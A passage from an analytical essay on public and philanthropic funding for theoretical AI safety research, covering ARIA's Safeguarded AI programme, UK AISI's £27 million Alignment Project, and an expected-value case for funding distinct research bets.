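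The programme has also relied on the vision of one director at a time. Dalrymple praised ARIA for backing directors to "steer into new directions before the picture is complete". That freedom let ARIA fund an approach that others doubted. It also let the agency shift the programme's focus from gatekeepers for powerful AI to secure software within two years, which leaves a researcher who joined to work on power grids with little security. Philanthropic support can end too, as MIRI's did after its 2020 grant.

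Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends, using its open-source tools. It is still unclear who will maintain the tools, write the documentation and set common standards. If new funders take on that work, a temporary programme could leave the field with more sources of support than it had before. Otherwise guaranteed-safe AI will go back to relying on a few small donors, though with better tools than it had in 2024.

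A programme can remain useful after its funding ends. HACMS had ended years before ARIA turned to verified software, but its results helped convince ARIA that such software could withstand attacks. To be useful in the same way, Safeguarded AI would have to produce a result that later funders find equally convincing.

### The Alignment Project

ARIA is no longer the only part of the British state that pays for theoretical safety research. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million (roughly $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, so the new fund was large for that part of the field.

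By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and AISI funded 60. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, and the average award was around £450,000.

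Only some of this is British public money. AISI lists 16 backers, including ARIA, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said its money would not influence the selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The programme has many funders, but applicants still go through one selection process.

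AISI hasn't published how much of the money went to theory. It arranged its priority areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and one reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". If only a fifth of the £27 million went to theory, that would be £5.4 million, the same as ARIA's original budget for its two phases of theory.

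Three projects that AISI chose as examples show how varied the work is. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's numbers during training. Developers can't usually predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could let researchers estimate how likely training is to produce a certain kind of network. The team will test whether this works at a useful scale and whether it helps them steer training towards safer solutions.

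Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, for instance, when designers should make an AI system forget something, an option that institutions for humans don't have.

LawZero's Scientist AI comes closest to guaranteed-safe AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, much as ARIA wants to separate an AI that searches for proofs from the program that verifies them. But Scientist AI's components communicate in natural language and its checker is a trained model, so the checker's approval is much weaker evidence than a formal proof, though it can cover questions that nobody knows how to formalise.

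AISI also tried to judge independently, and wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates". Two of its expert advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised its search for provable guarantees. Other advisers had closer links to philanthropy. Buck Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Zico Kolter had held one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants.

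The Alignment Project has proved less durable than it first seemed. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, which UK AISI expected to open in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

In the meantime Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had left to found Resolution with members of the team that ran the project. AISI has not said whether their departure affected the second round. Berger, whose own foundation was funding Resolution, told Smith that government safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. The state had assembled people who could judge alignment theory separately from philanthropic funders, and within a few months some of them had moved to an organisation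 that depends on the largest philanthropist.

The government gave AISI an extra £120 million in October 2026, but CNA's report doesn't mention a new fund for theory. UK AISI's *Grants* describes two earlier schemes, which focused on problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse and infrastructure failures.

The closest match to ARIA's programme outside Britain was NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The NSF programme didn't require proofs. No other state seems to be funding world models, safety specifications and proofs together on a similar scale.

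### What one distinct bet can add

A small programme can be valuable even if it barely changes the effective number of funders. What matters is whether it would succeed where the main approaches fail:

> Added chance of success = Pr(the main approaches fail) × Pr(the new approach works, given that they fail)

If the main approaches have a 40% chance of failing, and guaranteed-safe AI would work in 3% of those cases, it adds 1.2 percentage points to the overall chance of success. ARIA's $22 million a year would have increased the philanthropic giving in the table for 2025 by only 4%. Spending it on more of the research that philanthropists already funded might well have added less than 1.2 points, especially if the best projects already had funding.

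Researchers outside ARIA make similar arguments for variety. Resolution's founders think that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the companies used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want it, but still aren't doing it. He also argued that theorists can model superhuman AI mathematically before anyone builds it and look for ways a safety method would fail. In explaining its support for the Alignment Project, OpenAI similarly said that some research should still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale.

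Small grants have sometimes had large effects. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, now one of its most important grantees. This success was chosen with hindsight, and the many speculative grants that led nowhere are harder to remember. Still, a funder who looked only at shares of total spending would have ignored the MATS grant.

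The weak point in this case is the 3%. ARIA's original gatekeeper plan would have been most useful when other methods had failed. Verified software is more likely to work, but it would help less in those situations. By choosing it, ARIA has probably made some success more likely but given up part of what made the programme different.
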